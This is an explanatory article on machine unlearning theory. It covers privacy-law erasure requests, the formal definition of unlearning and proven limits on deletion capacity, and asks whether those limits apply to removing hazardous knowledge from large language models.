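# Does worst-case unlearning theory apply to removing knowledge from large language models?

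## Deleting training examples and removing knowledge: the two tasks

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of some training data from a trained model. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term in 2015, and researchers now use it for two tasks. In example deletion, the developer receives a list of training examples and must produce a model close to one trained without them. In concept-level removal, the developer wants to remove a body of knowledge or a capability, such as how to attack a computer network, regardless of which training examples it came from.

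Theorists have worked mostly on deleting training examples, and they have proved limits on how many a developer can delete before accuracy suffers. Much recent work on large language models aims instead to remove knowledge of particular concepts. Whether the limits apply to this second task depends on how much it has in common with the first.

### Erasure requests and retraining

Example deletion grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" in certain cases, such as when they withdraw consent or the organisation processed the data unlawfully. The article has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims, and no clause about trained models. Liu (2024),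 in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, points out that the right worked well for companies that kept structured data, such as Google, which could honour a request by removing links from its search index. A neural network has no such index, and training adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters, with each example slightly affecting many of them.

Regulators have nonetheless begun to apply the law to models themselves. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a company to delete users' data along with the models and algorithms derived from it. The European Data Protection Board, which keeps the regulation's application consistent across Europe, said in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such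 data through queries, is insignificant. According to the law firm Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*, the UK Information Commissioner's Office expects developers to offer a working right of erasure and will not accept technical complexity as an excuse. Lawyers who spoke to Mishra (2026) for *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle*, after a Delhi High Court ruling on the right to be forgotten, doubted that anyone can yet make a trained model forget specific data completely.

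One method that does work is to remove the forget set (the examples named in the deletion request) from the training data and train a new model from scratch on the retained data. The deleted examples have no influence on this retrained reference. It may still handle some of them correctly because it learned the same pattern from other examples. This doesn't mean the deletion failed, since deletion removes only what the model gained from those particular examples.

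Retraining from scratch for every deletion request is too slow and expensive. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) note in *Remember What You Want to Forget* that training a modern model can take weeks and use resources worth millions. The developer would also have to store the entire training set indefinitely. For language models, the developer must also find the text to remove. Liu gives the example of finding every Harry Potter reference in a trillion tokens (the word fragments that such models read).

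Developers can reduce the compute needed for deletion by splitting the training set into N parts, training a separate model on each and combining the predictions. They then have to retrain only the model that saw the deleted example, which takes roughly 1/N of the compute of full retraining. But large models owe much of their performance to training on all the data together, and splitting loses that benefit. Developers can also collect deletion requests and process them together at the next scheduled retraining. Theorists looked for a faster operation that changes the existing model so that the result is statistically close to what retraining would have produced.

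### The formal definition

Much of the theory builds on a definition from Sekhari and colleagues. A dataset S contains n examples drawn independently from one unknown distribution D. A learner, written A, takes S and returns a model A(S), which is a list of d parameters. It also saves side information T(S), statistics about the training data that may help with later deletions. An unlearner, written Ā, then receives the model, the side information and a forget set U of at most m examples from S, and returns a new model, Ā(U, A(S), T(S)). It does not receive the rest of the training data, so it cannot simply retrain. Sekhari and colleagues also want T(S) to stay the same size however large n becomes, so that it cannot contain a copy of the dataset. If T(S) is empty, the unlearner has only the model and the forget set, a setting called forget-only unlearning.

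An average is the simplest model for which this works. Suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the "model" is their mean, 5. To delete the 8, the unlearner multiplies the mean by four to get the total, 20, then subtracts 8 and divides by three. The result is 4, exactly the mean of the remaining numbers. The unlearner didn't need access to the 2, the 4 or the 6, and the result doesn't depend on the 8. Neural networks have no such shortcut, so the definition only requires the unlearned model to be close to one trained without the deleted data.

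Closeness here means a comparison of two runs. In one run the learner trains on all of S, and the unlearner then deletes U. In the other the learner trains on S∖U, the dataset without the forget set, and the unlearner processes an empty request, written ∅. Both runs involve chance, usually because the unlearner adds random noise to the parameters. The learner and unlearner together satisfy (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset S of size n, every forget set U of at most m examples and every set W of possible models,

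Pr[Ā(U, A(S), T(S)) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Ā(∅, A(S∖U), T(S∖U)) ∈ W] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged.

When δ is zero, no outcome can be more than e^ε times as probable in one run as in the other. If ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so a set of models that comes up 10% of the time when the learner never saw the forget set must come up between about 3.7% and 27.2% of the time after a deletion. With ε = 0.1, the range narrows to between about 9% and 11%. An observer who starts with even odds on whether the model ever trained on U and then inspects the finished model can become at most 73% confident at ε = 1, and at most 52.5% at ε = 0.1. A positive δ allows an outcome that would be impossible without the forget set to occur with probability at most δ, so theorists choose a tiny δ. If ε and δ are both zero, the two runs have identical distributions, as with the average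 above.

Because the definition by Sekhari and colleagues uses an empty request, no noise has to be added until the unlearner runs. An earlier definition by Antonio Ginart and colleagues compared the unlearner's output with the learner's output on S∖U, which forced the learner to add noise from the start, even if nobody ever asked for a deletion. In the later definition, the standard of comparison is still retraining without the forget set, plus whatever noise the unlearner adds.

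### Accuracy after deletion

An unlearner that throws the model away and returns random numbers satisfies the definition perfectly, because its output does not depend on any example. The definition must therefore be paired with a measure of how good the resulting model is.

A model with parameters w has a loss f(w, z), or penalty for error, on an example z. The test loss F(w) is the average of f(w, z) over fresh examples z from the distribution D, and F* is the lowest test loss that any model in the class can reach. Excess risk is F(w) − F*, averaged over the randomness in the data and in the algorithm. In the running example of an average, with squared error as the loss, excess risk is the squared distance between the estimate and the true mean, so an estimate that is off by 0.1 has an excess risk of 0.01.

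Sekhari and colleagues fix 0.01 as the acceptable level, remarking that any other small constant would do. Deletion capacity is then the largest forget set that the algorithms can handle within that level:

max { m : E[ max over U ⊆ S with |U| ≤ m of F(Ā(U, A(S), T(S))) − F* ] ≤ 0.01 }.

For each dataset, the formula picks the most damaging forget set of at most m examples, and only then averages over datasets. Deletion capacity is thus a worst-case quantity with respect to requests. It allows for the possibility that users might, by malice or bad luck, all withdraw the examples whose removal harms the model most. A typical batch of requests could do much less harm. The measure F always refers to the original distribution D, which includes the kind of data that the forget set came from.

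### Convex losses and differential privacy

Whether an unlearner can work with little compute depends on the shape of the loss. The loss on the training data is like the height of a landscape, where each position is a choice of parameters and training walks downhill. A loss is convex if the surface between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them. Any minimum that training reaches is then as low as the loss can go. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses. A strongly convex loss curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, like the inside of a bowl, and so has exactly one lowest point. Removing a few examples from a large dataset shifts that point only slightly, and an unlearner can estimate the shift from the slope and curvature at the old point. Any convex loss becomes strongly convex if the developer adds a small penalty for large parameters.

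Neural networks have non-convex losses, with many local minima of different depths. The result of training depends on the random starting parameters and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give different models. An unlearner therefore has no single lowest point to track. Sekhari and colleagues proved their results for convex losses and left non-convex losses to future research.

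Some of the theory borrows from differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed in 2006. A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing any single example changes the distribution of the resulting model only slightly, where "slightly" is measured by the same ε and δ as in the definition of unlearning. For neural networks, developers usually achieve this by capping each example's influence on every training step and adding noise. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) observe in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the developer of such a model can answer a request to delete one example by leaving the model unchanged. The guarantee weakens for larger requests. In the simplest case, with δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one example becomes kε for k examples, so ε = 0.1 for a single deletion becomes 10 for a hundred. That allows a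 likelihood ratio of up to e^10, about 22,000, which is too large to protect anyone. Differential privacy also has to hide every example equally, since nobody knows in advance which one will be deleted. An unlearning algorithm is given the forget set, and part of the theory concerns how many more deletions it can handle as a result.

### Removing hazardous knowledge from a language model

Developers of language models took up unlearning because of a different worry, that a model might help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Their main safeguard is to train the model to refuse such requests, but users keep finding prompts that get past the refusals. A model that lacked the knowledge couldn't provide it even then. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave this task its best-known form in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They wanted a model that could no longer answer questions about topics such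 as producing a biological agent, but could still explain how to culture yeast.

The WMDP Benchmark sorts knowledge by how hazardous it is. Unlearning should leave general biology and general computer security intact. The benchmark excludes direct instructions for weapons, because publishing them would itself be dangerous. It targets knowledge between these extremes, such as expert-level virology, choosing topics that are precursors to the most hazardous knowledge, closely related to it, or components of it. Removing these topics from a model is expected to remove much of the most hazardous knowledge too. Where to draw the line is a matter of judgement, since a virologist developing a vaccine needs some of the same facts.

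The forget set in this work consists of relevant research papers from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, and passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Li and colleagues describe the aim as "unlearning an entire distribution of hazardous knowledge given limited samples", which goes well beyond deleting a list of examples. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses text from much of the internet, where the same fact appears many times in different words. Liu's example is the statement that Joe Biden is the US president (as he was in 2024), which appears in news articles, books, text messages and blog posts. A developer could delete any handful of these documents perfectly and the model would still know the fact. The same is true of a laboratory technique that textbooks, papers and forum posts all describe.

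Developers also cannot easily gather the rest. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) say in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that it is sometimes infeasible to trace which training data gave a model a particular piece of knowledge. Researchers outside the companies usually cannot inspect the pretraining data, and Triantafillou and colleagues note that the documents in the forget set may never have been part of it. In that case U is not a subset of S, and the formal definition does not apply as written. Someone also has to choose what belongs in the target, since this cannot be determined from a dataset. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model told to forget bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or also the broader chemistry behind them.

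Researchers also judge success differently in the two tasks. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that fully retraining a language model is generally infeasible, so researchers have no retrained model to compare with and instead test what the model remembers. Li and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with four options, on which a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. They counted a removal as successful if the score on hazardous questions fell towards that level while scores on tests of general knowledge and conversation changed little.

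| | Example deletion | Concept-level removal |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The influence of particular training examples | A body of knowledge or a capability, whichever examples it came from |
| Forget set | At most m of the n training examples, listed exactly | A sample of relevant documents, possibly from outside the training data |
| Model | In most theorems, one with a convex loss | A large neural network with a non-convex loss |
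| Success | Hard to tell from the retrained reference, with excess risk within 0.01 | Near-chance scores on hazardous questions, with general scores preserved |

These differences stem from which model the unlearned one should resemble. Triantafillou and colleagues describe two possible targets. One is a model trained on everything except the forget set, and the other is a model trained on everything except the complete concept set, meaning every training example that carries the unwanted knowledge. The deletion theorems use the first target, but a developer who wants a model ignorant of weapons needs something close to the second. The two targets are the same only if the forget set contains the complete concept set.

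## What the deletion bounds prove

A lower bound on deletion capacity proves that some method can delete at least a certain number of examples while excess risk stays within the permitted level. An upper bound proves that, on at least one problem, no method of a given kind can delete more than a certain number. The names swap when the same results are stated in terms of error, so an upper bound on capacity becomes a lower bound on error. Most of the formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how capacity changes with the number of examples n or the number of parameters d, but not how many examples can actually be deleted.

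### Deleting coin flips

In a simple example, the dataset is n coin flips, recorded as ones and zeros. The model is a single number w, an estimate of how often the coin gives a one, and its loss on a flip z is (w − z)². For a fair coin the best estimate is 0.5, so an estimate of 0.4 or 0.6 has an excess risk of 0.01.

Suppose exactly half of the flips are ones, so that their average is 0.5, and m people ask to delete their flips, all of them ones. The retained data then have n/2 − m ones among n − m flips. Refitting the model to them lowers the estimate by

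0.5 − (n/2 − m)/(n − m) = m/(2(n − m)).

This shift reaches 0.1 when m = n/6. With 600 flips, deleting 100 of the 300 ones leaves 200 ones among 500 flips, and the estimate falls to 0.4. For this coin, refitting has a deletion capacity of n/6, ignoring the sampling noise that keeps real flips from splitting exactly in half.

The refitted model is the retrained reference, so it satisfies the definition exactly, with ε = δ = 0, and it has the lowest possible loss on the retained data. Sekhari and colleagues use the example to show that such a model can still do badly on fresh data. Its excess risk rose because the people who withdrew were unrepresentative. If 100 randomly chosen people had withdrawn instead, about 50 of their flips would have been ones and the estimate would have stayed close to 0.5.

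Fewer deletions do the same damage when the informative examples are rare. If a coin gives a one only 10% of the time, deleting all the ones takes n/10 requests and lowers the estimate from 0.1 to 0. With 600 examples, the excess risk is again 0.01, but after 60 deletions instead of 100.

### A limit that holds for every method

The definition of unlearning also prevents methods other than refitting from using the deleted flips to correct the estimate. Such a method could treat the deletion of 100 ones and no zeros as evidence that the requests were unrepresentative, and return 0.5 instead of 0.4. But its output must be close to that of a run on the 500 retained flips alone, and that run has no information about the deleted flips.

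A learner that always answers 0.5 would satisfy the definition and do well on a fair coin, so a limit has to involve more than one possible coin. Suppose one coin gives ones 60% of the time and another gives them 40% of the time. A thousand flips would produce about 600 ones and 400 zeros for the first coin, and about 400 ones and 600 zeros for the second. Deleting 200 ones from the first dataset or 200 zeros from the second leaves about 400 of each. Under an exact guarantee, the unlearner must behave identically in both cases, but any single answer is at least 0.1 away from the true probability for one of the coins. Once requests can cover more than a fifth of the data, no method can keep its excess risk within 0.01 on every coin. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the unlearner may favour the right answer by a factor of up to e, and the same calculation puts the threshold at about a third of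 the data.

Sekhari and colleagues prove a limit of this kind as their Theorem 1. For ε = 1 and δ ≤ 0.005, there is a problem with a strongly convex loss on which every pair of learner and unlearner has a deletion capacity of at most cn, where c is a constant below 1. The limit holds even if the unlearner has access to all the retained data. Their proof uses two overlapping uniform distributions with slightly different means in place of the two coins. An adversary deletes the samples that fall outside the overlap, so the remaining samples look the same whichever distribution they came from, and no single method can estimate both means well.

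They give no value for c, and the constants in the printed proof are loose. At ε = 1, the resulting lower bound on the sum of the two errors is at most about 0.012, even when m = n, so the coin example gives a more useful figure. The problem has only one parameter, so this limit does not come from the size of the model.

### Methods that leave the model unchanged

A developer who retrains the model can delete a constant fraction of the data, but has to keep the dataset. At the other extreme, a developer can store nothing, train with differential privacy strong enough to hide any group of m examples, and leave the model unchanged after each deletion request. The drawback is that this training adds noise to the model.

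Sekhari and colleagues showed that this approach can delete a number of examples of order nε/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, removed the loose factors and proved a matching limit. Their results concern convex losses that are also Lipschitz, which means that moving the parameters by one unit changes the loss by at most a fixed amount. For a permitted excess risk of α, the capacity is of order

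nεα/√(d log(1/δ)).

The promise follows from an existing private version of gradient descent, whose excess risk is of order 1/√n + √d/(ρn). ρ measures how much any one example can influence the finished model, and smaller values mean more noise. To hide m examples instead of one, the developer divides ρ by m, which raises the excess risk to order 1/√n + m√(d log(1/δ))/(εn). When n is large enough that the 1/√n term is negligible, setting the second term equal to α and solving for m gives the capacity.

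Capacity is proportional to the amount of data, ε and the permitted loss of accuracy, α. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, because noise must be added in every direction in which the parameters could move. Going from 10,000 parameters to a million divides the capacity by ten if nothing else changes. For strongly convex losses, the formula has √α in place of α. At α = 0.01, √α is 0.1, so the capacity is about ten times larger, constants aside.

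Huang and Canonne prove the limit using a result by Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman about publishing averages privately. Suppose each person in a dataset answers d yes-or-no questions, and an organisation wants to publish the share who said yes to each. To do so privately with a typical error of α per question, it needs at least on the order of √(d log(1/δ))/(εα) people. Huang and Canonne choose a linear loss whose best model points in the direction of the data's average. Anyone with an accurate model can compute an accurate average from it, so private training on this loss cannot be more accurate than private averaging.

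This result covers hiding one person at a time, but the unlearning limit must cover m. Huang and Canonne extend it by taking N = n/m people and repeating each person's answers m times, which makes a dataset of n rows with the same average. A method that hides any m rows of this dataset also hides any one of the N people, so the limit for N people applies to it. Its error is therefore at least of order m√(d log(1/δ))/(nε). Solving for m gives the same formula as the promise.

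Huang and Canonne state their limit for every unlearner without side information, but they treat the unlearner as differentially private in their proof, and an unlearner that uses the forget set need not be. For example, an unlearner that has the average of 2, 4, 6 and 8 can delete the 8 exactly by subtracting it, without adding noise. The same subtraction works for averages in any number of dimensions. Their limit is therefore tight for methods that return the same model whichever examples people ask to delete, but limits on forget-only unlearning need other proofs.

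### Storing statistics for later deletions

Sekhari and colleagues also prove a better promise, for an unlearner that uses the forget set and some stored statistics. For convex losses whose slope and curvature change gradually as the parameters move, it can delete at least a number of examples of order

n√ε/(d log(1/δ))^(1/4)

while excess risk stays within 0.01. With 10,000 parameters, the capacity of a method that leaves the model unchanged shrinks by a factor of √d = 100, while here it shrinks by d^(1/4) = 10.

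The learner first trains to the lowest point of the training loss, ŵ. It then stores the Hessian, a d × d table that describes how the loss curves in every direction at ŵ. When a request arrives, the unlearner takes four steps:

1. It subtracts the curvature of the deleted examples from the stored total, which gives the curvature Ĥ of the loss on the retained data.
2. It works out the slope of that loss at ŵ. The slopes of all n examples add up to zero there, since ŵ is a minimum, so the slopes of the retained examples must add up to minus those of the deleted ones. The unlearner can compute this from the forget set alone.
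3. It moves to ŵ + (1/(n − m)) Ĥ⁻¹ Σ ∇f(ŵ, z), where the sum runs over the deleted examples and ∇f is the slope of the loss. If the loss were exactly quadratic, this would be the lowest point for the retained data.
4. It adds random noise to hide the remaining error.

The fourth step needs little noise because the remaining error is small. Deleting m examples moves the lowest point by at most 2mL/(λn), where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of movement and λ is the minimum curvature. The error of the quadratic approximation grows with the square of that movement, so it is at most of order m²/n². Deleting 1% of the data moves the lowest point by at most order 1/100, and the unlearner's result is within order 1/10,000 of the new lowest point. Differential privacy needs more noise because it has to hide the whole movement. For squared error the curvature is constant, so the approximation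 is exact and the unlearner needs no noise, as with the average above.

The excess risk after deletion has two main parts: a noise term of order √d · m²√log(1/δ)/(εn²), and a term of order at most m/n from the movement of the loss's lowest point. Setting the noise term to 0.01 and solving for m gives the capacity, which is proportional to 1/d^(1/4) rather than 1/√d because the noise term grows with m². Even without noise, the m/n term would limit the capacity to a fraction of n.

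The developer has to store d² numbers, or 100 million for a model with 10,000 parameters, however large the dataset is. The unlearner has to invert a d × d matrix for each request. Sekhari and colleagues use the penalty on large parameters to extend the method to all convex losses. They do not prove that n/d^(1/4) is the best possible order for methods that store only statistics, and they leave open whether any limit on capacity must depend on d.

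The algorithm handles all the requests in one batch. Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022), in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*, reach the same order of capacity when requests arrive over time. Their unlearner inverts the curvature table once and reuses it, so the time for m successive deletions grows as md² instead of md³. They also prove that their method and all earlier approximate ones can fail if developers tuned their training settings on the data. For example, if a developer chose the size of the penalty by cross-validation (training on part of the data and testing on the rest), the deleted examples may have influenced that choice, and updating the parameters does not undo it. The guarantees therefore hold only if developers choose their settings without using the training data.

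### The best possible accuracy after deletion

Both guarantees shrink as the model grows, but retraining on the retained data has no such penalty, so they don't necessarily mean that forgetting is harder for larger models. In *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026) asked how accurate any unlearner can be with unlimited storage and compute, and whether any method beats retraining.

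They assume a loss that is Lipschitz, strongly convex and smooth, which means that its curvature lies between a fixed minimum μ and a fixed maximum β. The ratio β/μ is the condition number, and it is large when the bowl is much steeper in some directions than in others. They also assume that the parameters come from a bounded convex region, that the best model has zero slope, and that requests leave at least a constant fraction of the data. The unlearner may keep the entire dataset. Under these conditions, the lowest excess risk that any method can guarantee is of order

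1/n + (m/n)² e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

This formula gives both an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound is larger by a factor of the condition number, and the two match up to a constant for estimating an average inside a unit ball.

The 1/n term is sampling error, which exists even without deletions because n examples don't determine the best model exactly. The factor (m/n)² comes from retraining without the forget set. Removing a share m/n of the data can move the lowest point of the loss by a distance proportional to m/n, and near that point a smooth loss rises with the square of the distance. In the coin example the shift was m/(2(n − m)), and its square has the same form. The two terms are equal when m = √n. With a million examples, deleting 1,000 adds about as much error as sampling does, while deleting 100,000 adds 10,000 times as much.

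The exponential factor is the fraction of the retraining penalty that remains when the best possible method uses a looser guarantee. It is close to 1 unless ε is comparable to d. With 100 parameters and ε = 1, it is 0.98, so the method removes 2% of the penalty. At ε = 100 it is 0.14, but that guarantee allows some outcomes to be e^100 times as likely after a deletion as they would be without the forget set. Retraining satisfies the strictest guarantee, ε = 0, and except in models with very few parameters, no method with a useful guarantee can be more accurate by more than a constant factor.

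### Why retraining is hard to beat

After a request, an unlearner with full storage can compute two models, one trained on all the data and one trained on the retained data. When the requests are unrepresentative, the full-data model is usually more accurate, so it is preferable to return that one. In the reference run, however, the algorithm has only the retained data. The full-data model could be anywhere within some distance r of the retained-data model, depending on which examples were deleted. For the two runs to be hard to tell apart, the reference run must sometimes return a model near each of these possible positions.

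That spreads its probability thinly, because in d dimensions a ball with half the radius has only 1/2^d of the volume. The guarantee allows the unlearner to return models from any region at most e^ε times as often as the reference run does, so getting within r/2 of the full-data model most of the time requires e^ε to be about 2^d, or ε ≈ 0.69d. That is ε ≈ 7 for 10 parameters and ε ≈ 693 for 1,000. More generally, the unlearner can get within about r·e^(−ε/d) of the full-data model, and squaring this distance gives the exponential factor in the rate, apart from the "+2".

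Regehr and colleagues build an algorithm that, with high probability, returns a random point from a small ball around the full-data model, and otherwise returns a point from a wide ball around the retained-data model. In the reference run, which uses only the retained data, both balls have the same centre. They choose the probabilities so that the likelihood of any returned model differs between the two runs by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is much larger than d, the algorithm nearly always returns a model very close to the one trained on all the data, including the deleted examples. It is then exponentially more accurate than retraining, but only because the guarantee has become too weak to remove much.

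The "+2" comes from a stricter standard of accuracy than the one in deletion capacity. Regehr and colleagues also require the reference run to be accurate, and it loses accuracy each time it returns a distant model. Under the older standard, which counts only accuracy after an actual deletion, the factor becomes e^(−2ε/d). The method that achieves this returns a deliberately noisy model when the dataset has fewer than n examples and the deletion request is empty, so that its output after real deletions is easier to hide. Regehr and colleagues think this goes against the spirit of unlearning and recommend the stricter standard.

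### The lower-bound proof

To show that no unlearner can do better, Regehr and colleagues construct many problems that become identical after deletion. Each problem has its own hidden vector v in d dimensions, with length between 1/2 and 1. A training example is v with probability m/(5n) and the zero vector otherwise. The task is to estimate the average, which is m/(5n) times v. Only the rare non-zero examples contain information about v.

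With n = 10,000 and m = 1,000, each example has a 2% chance of being non-zero, so a dataset contains about 200 non-zero examples. The chance of more than 1,000 is at most 2^(−1000). A request for 1,000 deletions can therefore nearly always remove every non-zero example, along with enough zeros to reach 1,000. The remaining 9,000 examples are then all zeros, whatever the direction v.

The rest of the proof is a counting argument:

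1. Regehr and colleagues choose a large set of directions that are all at least some distance τ apart. There is room for at least about ½(1/τ)^d of them, so their number grows exponentially with d.
2. If the unlearner is accurate, its output after the deletion must usually be near the true average for whichever direction generated the data. The regions around these averages do not overlap.
3. The unlearning guarantee requires each of these outputs to be distributed almost as if the algorithm had seen only zeros. That single reference run must therefore land in every one of the regions, each with a probability of at least about e^(−ε).
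4. The reference run must also be accurate, and the right answer for a dataset of zeros is zero. Every region is some way from zero, so each visit adds to the run's error.

If there are many regions and ε is small, the reference run cannot visit them all often enough and still be accurate. The unlearner can satisfy the guarantee only by being less accurate, which allows fewer and larger regions. Balancing accuracy against the guarantee gives an error of at least order (m/n)² e^(−2ε/(d+2)). This is the two-coin argument with exponentially many coins. It holds for any stored information and any amount of compute, because the difficulty comes from the definition of unlearning.

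The construction is also a worst case because the examples that matter, the non-zero ones, are rare enough for one request to cover, and the request removes all of them. The test distribution still contains non-zero examples, so the unlearner's error includes errors caused by not knowing what was removed.

### Comparing the methods

Regehr and colleagues compare methods under the strictest form of the guarantee, with δ = 0. The last column below gives each bound's value for 100 parameters, ε = 1 and a request to delete 1% of the data, leaving out constants and the 1/n term.

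| Method | Stored for later | Excess risk at δ = 0 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, model unchanged | Nothing | 1/n + d²m²/(ε²n²) | 1 |
| Stored curvature (Sekhari and colleagues) | d² numbers | 1/n + (m/n)² + d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 0.0002 |
| Retraining | All the data | 1/n + (m/n)² | 0.0001 |
| Best possible | All the data | 1/n + (m/n)² e^(−2ε/(d+2)) | 0.000098 |

These rates assume δ = 0, so they are not directly comparable with the (ε, δ) capacities given earlier. With δ = 0, the length of the noise vector grows in proportion to d, while a small positive δ permits Gaussian noise whose length grows only with √d. For strongly convex losses, Huang and Canonne's capacity corresponds to a penalty of d log(1/δ)m²/(ε²n²). In the example, with δ equal to one in a million, the penalty is about 0.14 instead of 1.

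Storing curvature statistics increases capacity by a similar margin under either guarantee, but mixing the two guarantees can hide the gain. At δ = 0, capacity shrinks with d for an unchanged model and with √d for the method with stored curvature. With a positive δ, the rates are √d and d^(1/4). Taking the first method's capacity from the (ε, δ) results and the second's from the table gives √d for both, so storing statistics would appear to gain nothing.

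Choosing a positive δ does not help the best possible method, because Regehr and colleagues prove their limit for every δ up to 1/5 and their own algorithm reaches it with δ = 0. The number of parameters, d, also does not make the best possible accuracy worse than that of retraining. The dependence on d in the first two rows comes from deleting without the original data, and nobody has proved how much of that dependence is unavoidable. Regehr and colleagues leave open the best rate for an unlearner with limited storage or compute, and the extension to non-convex losses.

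## The case that the bounds limit language models

The deletion bounds come from small convex problems, and none of them covers transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. The case for applying them to language models anyway starts from the requirement that the guarantee hold for every dataset and every request. A newer result about methods that see only the model and the forget set supports this case.

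### From averages to every method

A limit on estimating averages matters even for a model with billions of parameters, because it applies to any unlearning method guaranteed to work for all strongly convex losses. One such loss is the squared distance between the model's parameters and an example, and the parameters that minimize its total over a dataset are the average of the examples. A method with this guarantee must therefore estimate averages accurately after a deletion.

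Regehr and colleagues use this step to extend their limit on averages to the whole class. If the slope of the loss is at most L and its curvature is at least μ, then for every method there is some problem in the class where the excess risk is at least L²/μ times the rate given earlier for averages. This factor grows as the loss gets flatter, for instance when the penalty on large parameters is tiny.

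The argument extends to neural networks because some of them compute averages. A network that ignores its input and outputs trainable constants does this when trained on squared error. An unlearning method that worked for every neural network would therefore work for averages too. Adding harder problems to a class can't make the whole class easier to handle, so non-convex training doesn't make a universal guarantee possible.

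No developer can therefore have a method that works on any model and any dataset, gives a guarantee such as ε = 1, and is always much more accurate than retraining. A developer can still succeed on a particular model, because the bound shows only that each method fails on some problem, which can differ between methods. For example, a learner that always estimates a coin's probability of heads as 0.5 is wrong about most coins but exactly right about a fair one. Someone who maintains a single language model needs a method to work only for one architecture, one loss and one body of text.

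### What a proof about transformers would need

Transformers trained on text with the usual loss are a narrower class than all neural networks, and the hard problems may not arise within that class. Proving that they do would require finding texts on which training a transformer amounts to solving one of them.

The last layer is the easiest place to try to apply the limit. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, point out that developers often adapt a large model by training only a linear classifier on top of it. The layers below don't change, so they turn each text into a fixed list of numbers. With a small penalty on large parameters, the classifier's loss is strongly convex. Proving that the limit applies would require texts whose lists of numbers resemble the hard dataset, in which most examples carry no signal and a few point in a hidden direction.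 The proof would also have to assume that the lower layers never trained on the forget set, since they would otherwise retain some of its influence.

Such a proof would cover a classifier built on a language model, such as a filter that flags dangerous prompts, but not what the model learned in pretraining, which involves every layer. The limit might also be small. For a request to remove 0.1% of the examples, (m/n)² is one millionth, which the factor L²/μ scales up or down.

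A storage limit already exists for the last layer. According to Lu and colleagues, Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and others proved in 2025 that exact unlearning of a linear classifier requires keeping the entire training set. This holds however the developer produced the classifier's numerical inputs.

### Two datasets behind one model

Regehr and colleagues let the unlearner keep all the data, but many methods for language models keep none. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) proved in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that forget-only unlearning is not always possible. They compare an unlearner with the retrained reference and, to exclude methods that return noise, require that a request to forget nothing leave the model nearly unchanged.

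The main example is a learner that sorts numbers into positive and negative. It returns the smallest positive example as a threshold and treats every number from there upwards as positive. It returns 3 whether the positive examples are 3 and 4 or 3 and 9. If someone then asks to delete the 3, retraining would give 4 for the first dataset and 9 for the second. A forget-only unlearner receives the same model and the same forget set in both cases, so it has to respond in the same way and cannot match retraining on both.

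Choosing at random between 4 and 9 doesn't help much. Suppose the reference run, in which the learner never saw the 3, returns an answer within 2 of the correct threshold 99.9% of the time. The ranges 2 to 6 and 7 to 11 don't overlap, so for at least one of them, the unlearner's answer falls outside the range at least half the time. The reference run for that dataset falls outside the range only 0.1% of the time. The two probabilities differ by a factor of at least 500, so ε is at least ln 500, or about 6.2. Lowering ε would require a noisier, and therefore less accurate, reference run.

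Radić and colleagues generalise this to what they call a shared-deletion example. It consists of N datasets that all contain the forget set and all produce the same model, but whose retrained models are at least a distance Δ apart. Let u be the probability that an empty request moves a retrained model by more than some distance r, with r below Δ/2. They state their theorem using the Rényi divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. For a deterministic learner and a guarantee with δ = 0, it becomes

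ε ≥ max { ln N + ln(1 − u), ln((N − 1)/N) − ln u }.

With N = 2 and u = 0.001, the second term gives the 6.2 above. The first term matters when there are many datasets. If N = 1,000 and u = 0.01, the unlearner has to divide its probability among 1,000 separate regions, so at least one region gets at most 0.1%. The reference run for that region's dataset falls in the region 99% of the time, so ε is at least 6.9.

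The same thing happens with the support vector machine, a widely used learner that separates two classes with a straight boundary and leaves the widest possible gap between them. The hard-margin version returns the shortest vector w for which y⟨w, x⟩ is at least 1 for every example x with label y = ±1. Suppose two datasets share the positive example (0.1, 0). The first also has a positive at (0.1, 0.1) and a negative at (−0.1, −0.1). The second has a positive at (0.1, −0.1) and a negative at (−0.1, 0.1). Both produce w = (10, 0). Retraining without the shared example gives (5, 5) for the first and (5, −5) for the second, a distance of 10. If all the coordinates are ten times smaller, the distance is 100.

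This distance has no upper limit. Radić and colleagues therefore conclude that no forget-only unlearner that adds a fixed amount of Gaussian noise can satisfy a finite ε for all datasets, even when each request covers only one example. At a distance of 100 in two dimensions, with noise of standard deviation 1, their bound puts ε above 270. The result is weaker if the learner returns only the direction of w. The two retrained directions are then at right angles, the distance between them is √2, and enough noise can hide the difference, though it reduces accuracy.

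### How much a model must remember

These failures occur because training discarded information that the unlearner later needs. Radić and colleagues measure how much information a model would have to keep as the mutual information, in bits, between the model and its training data.

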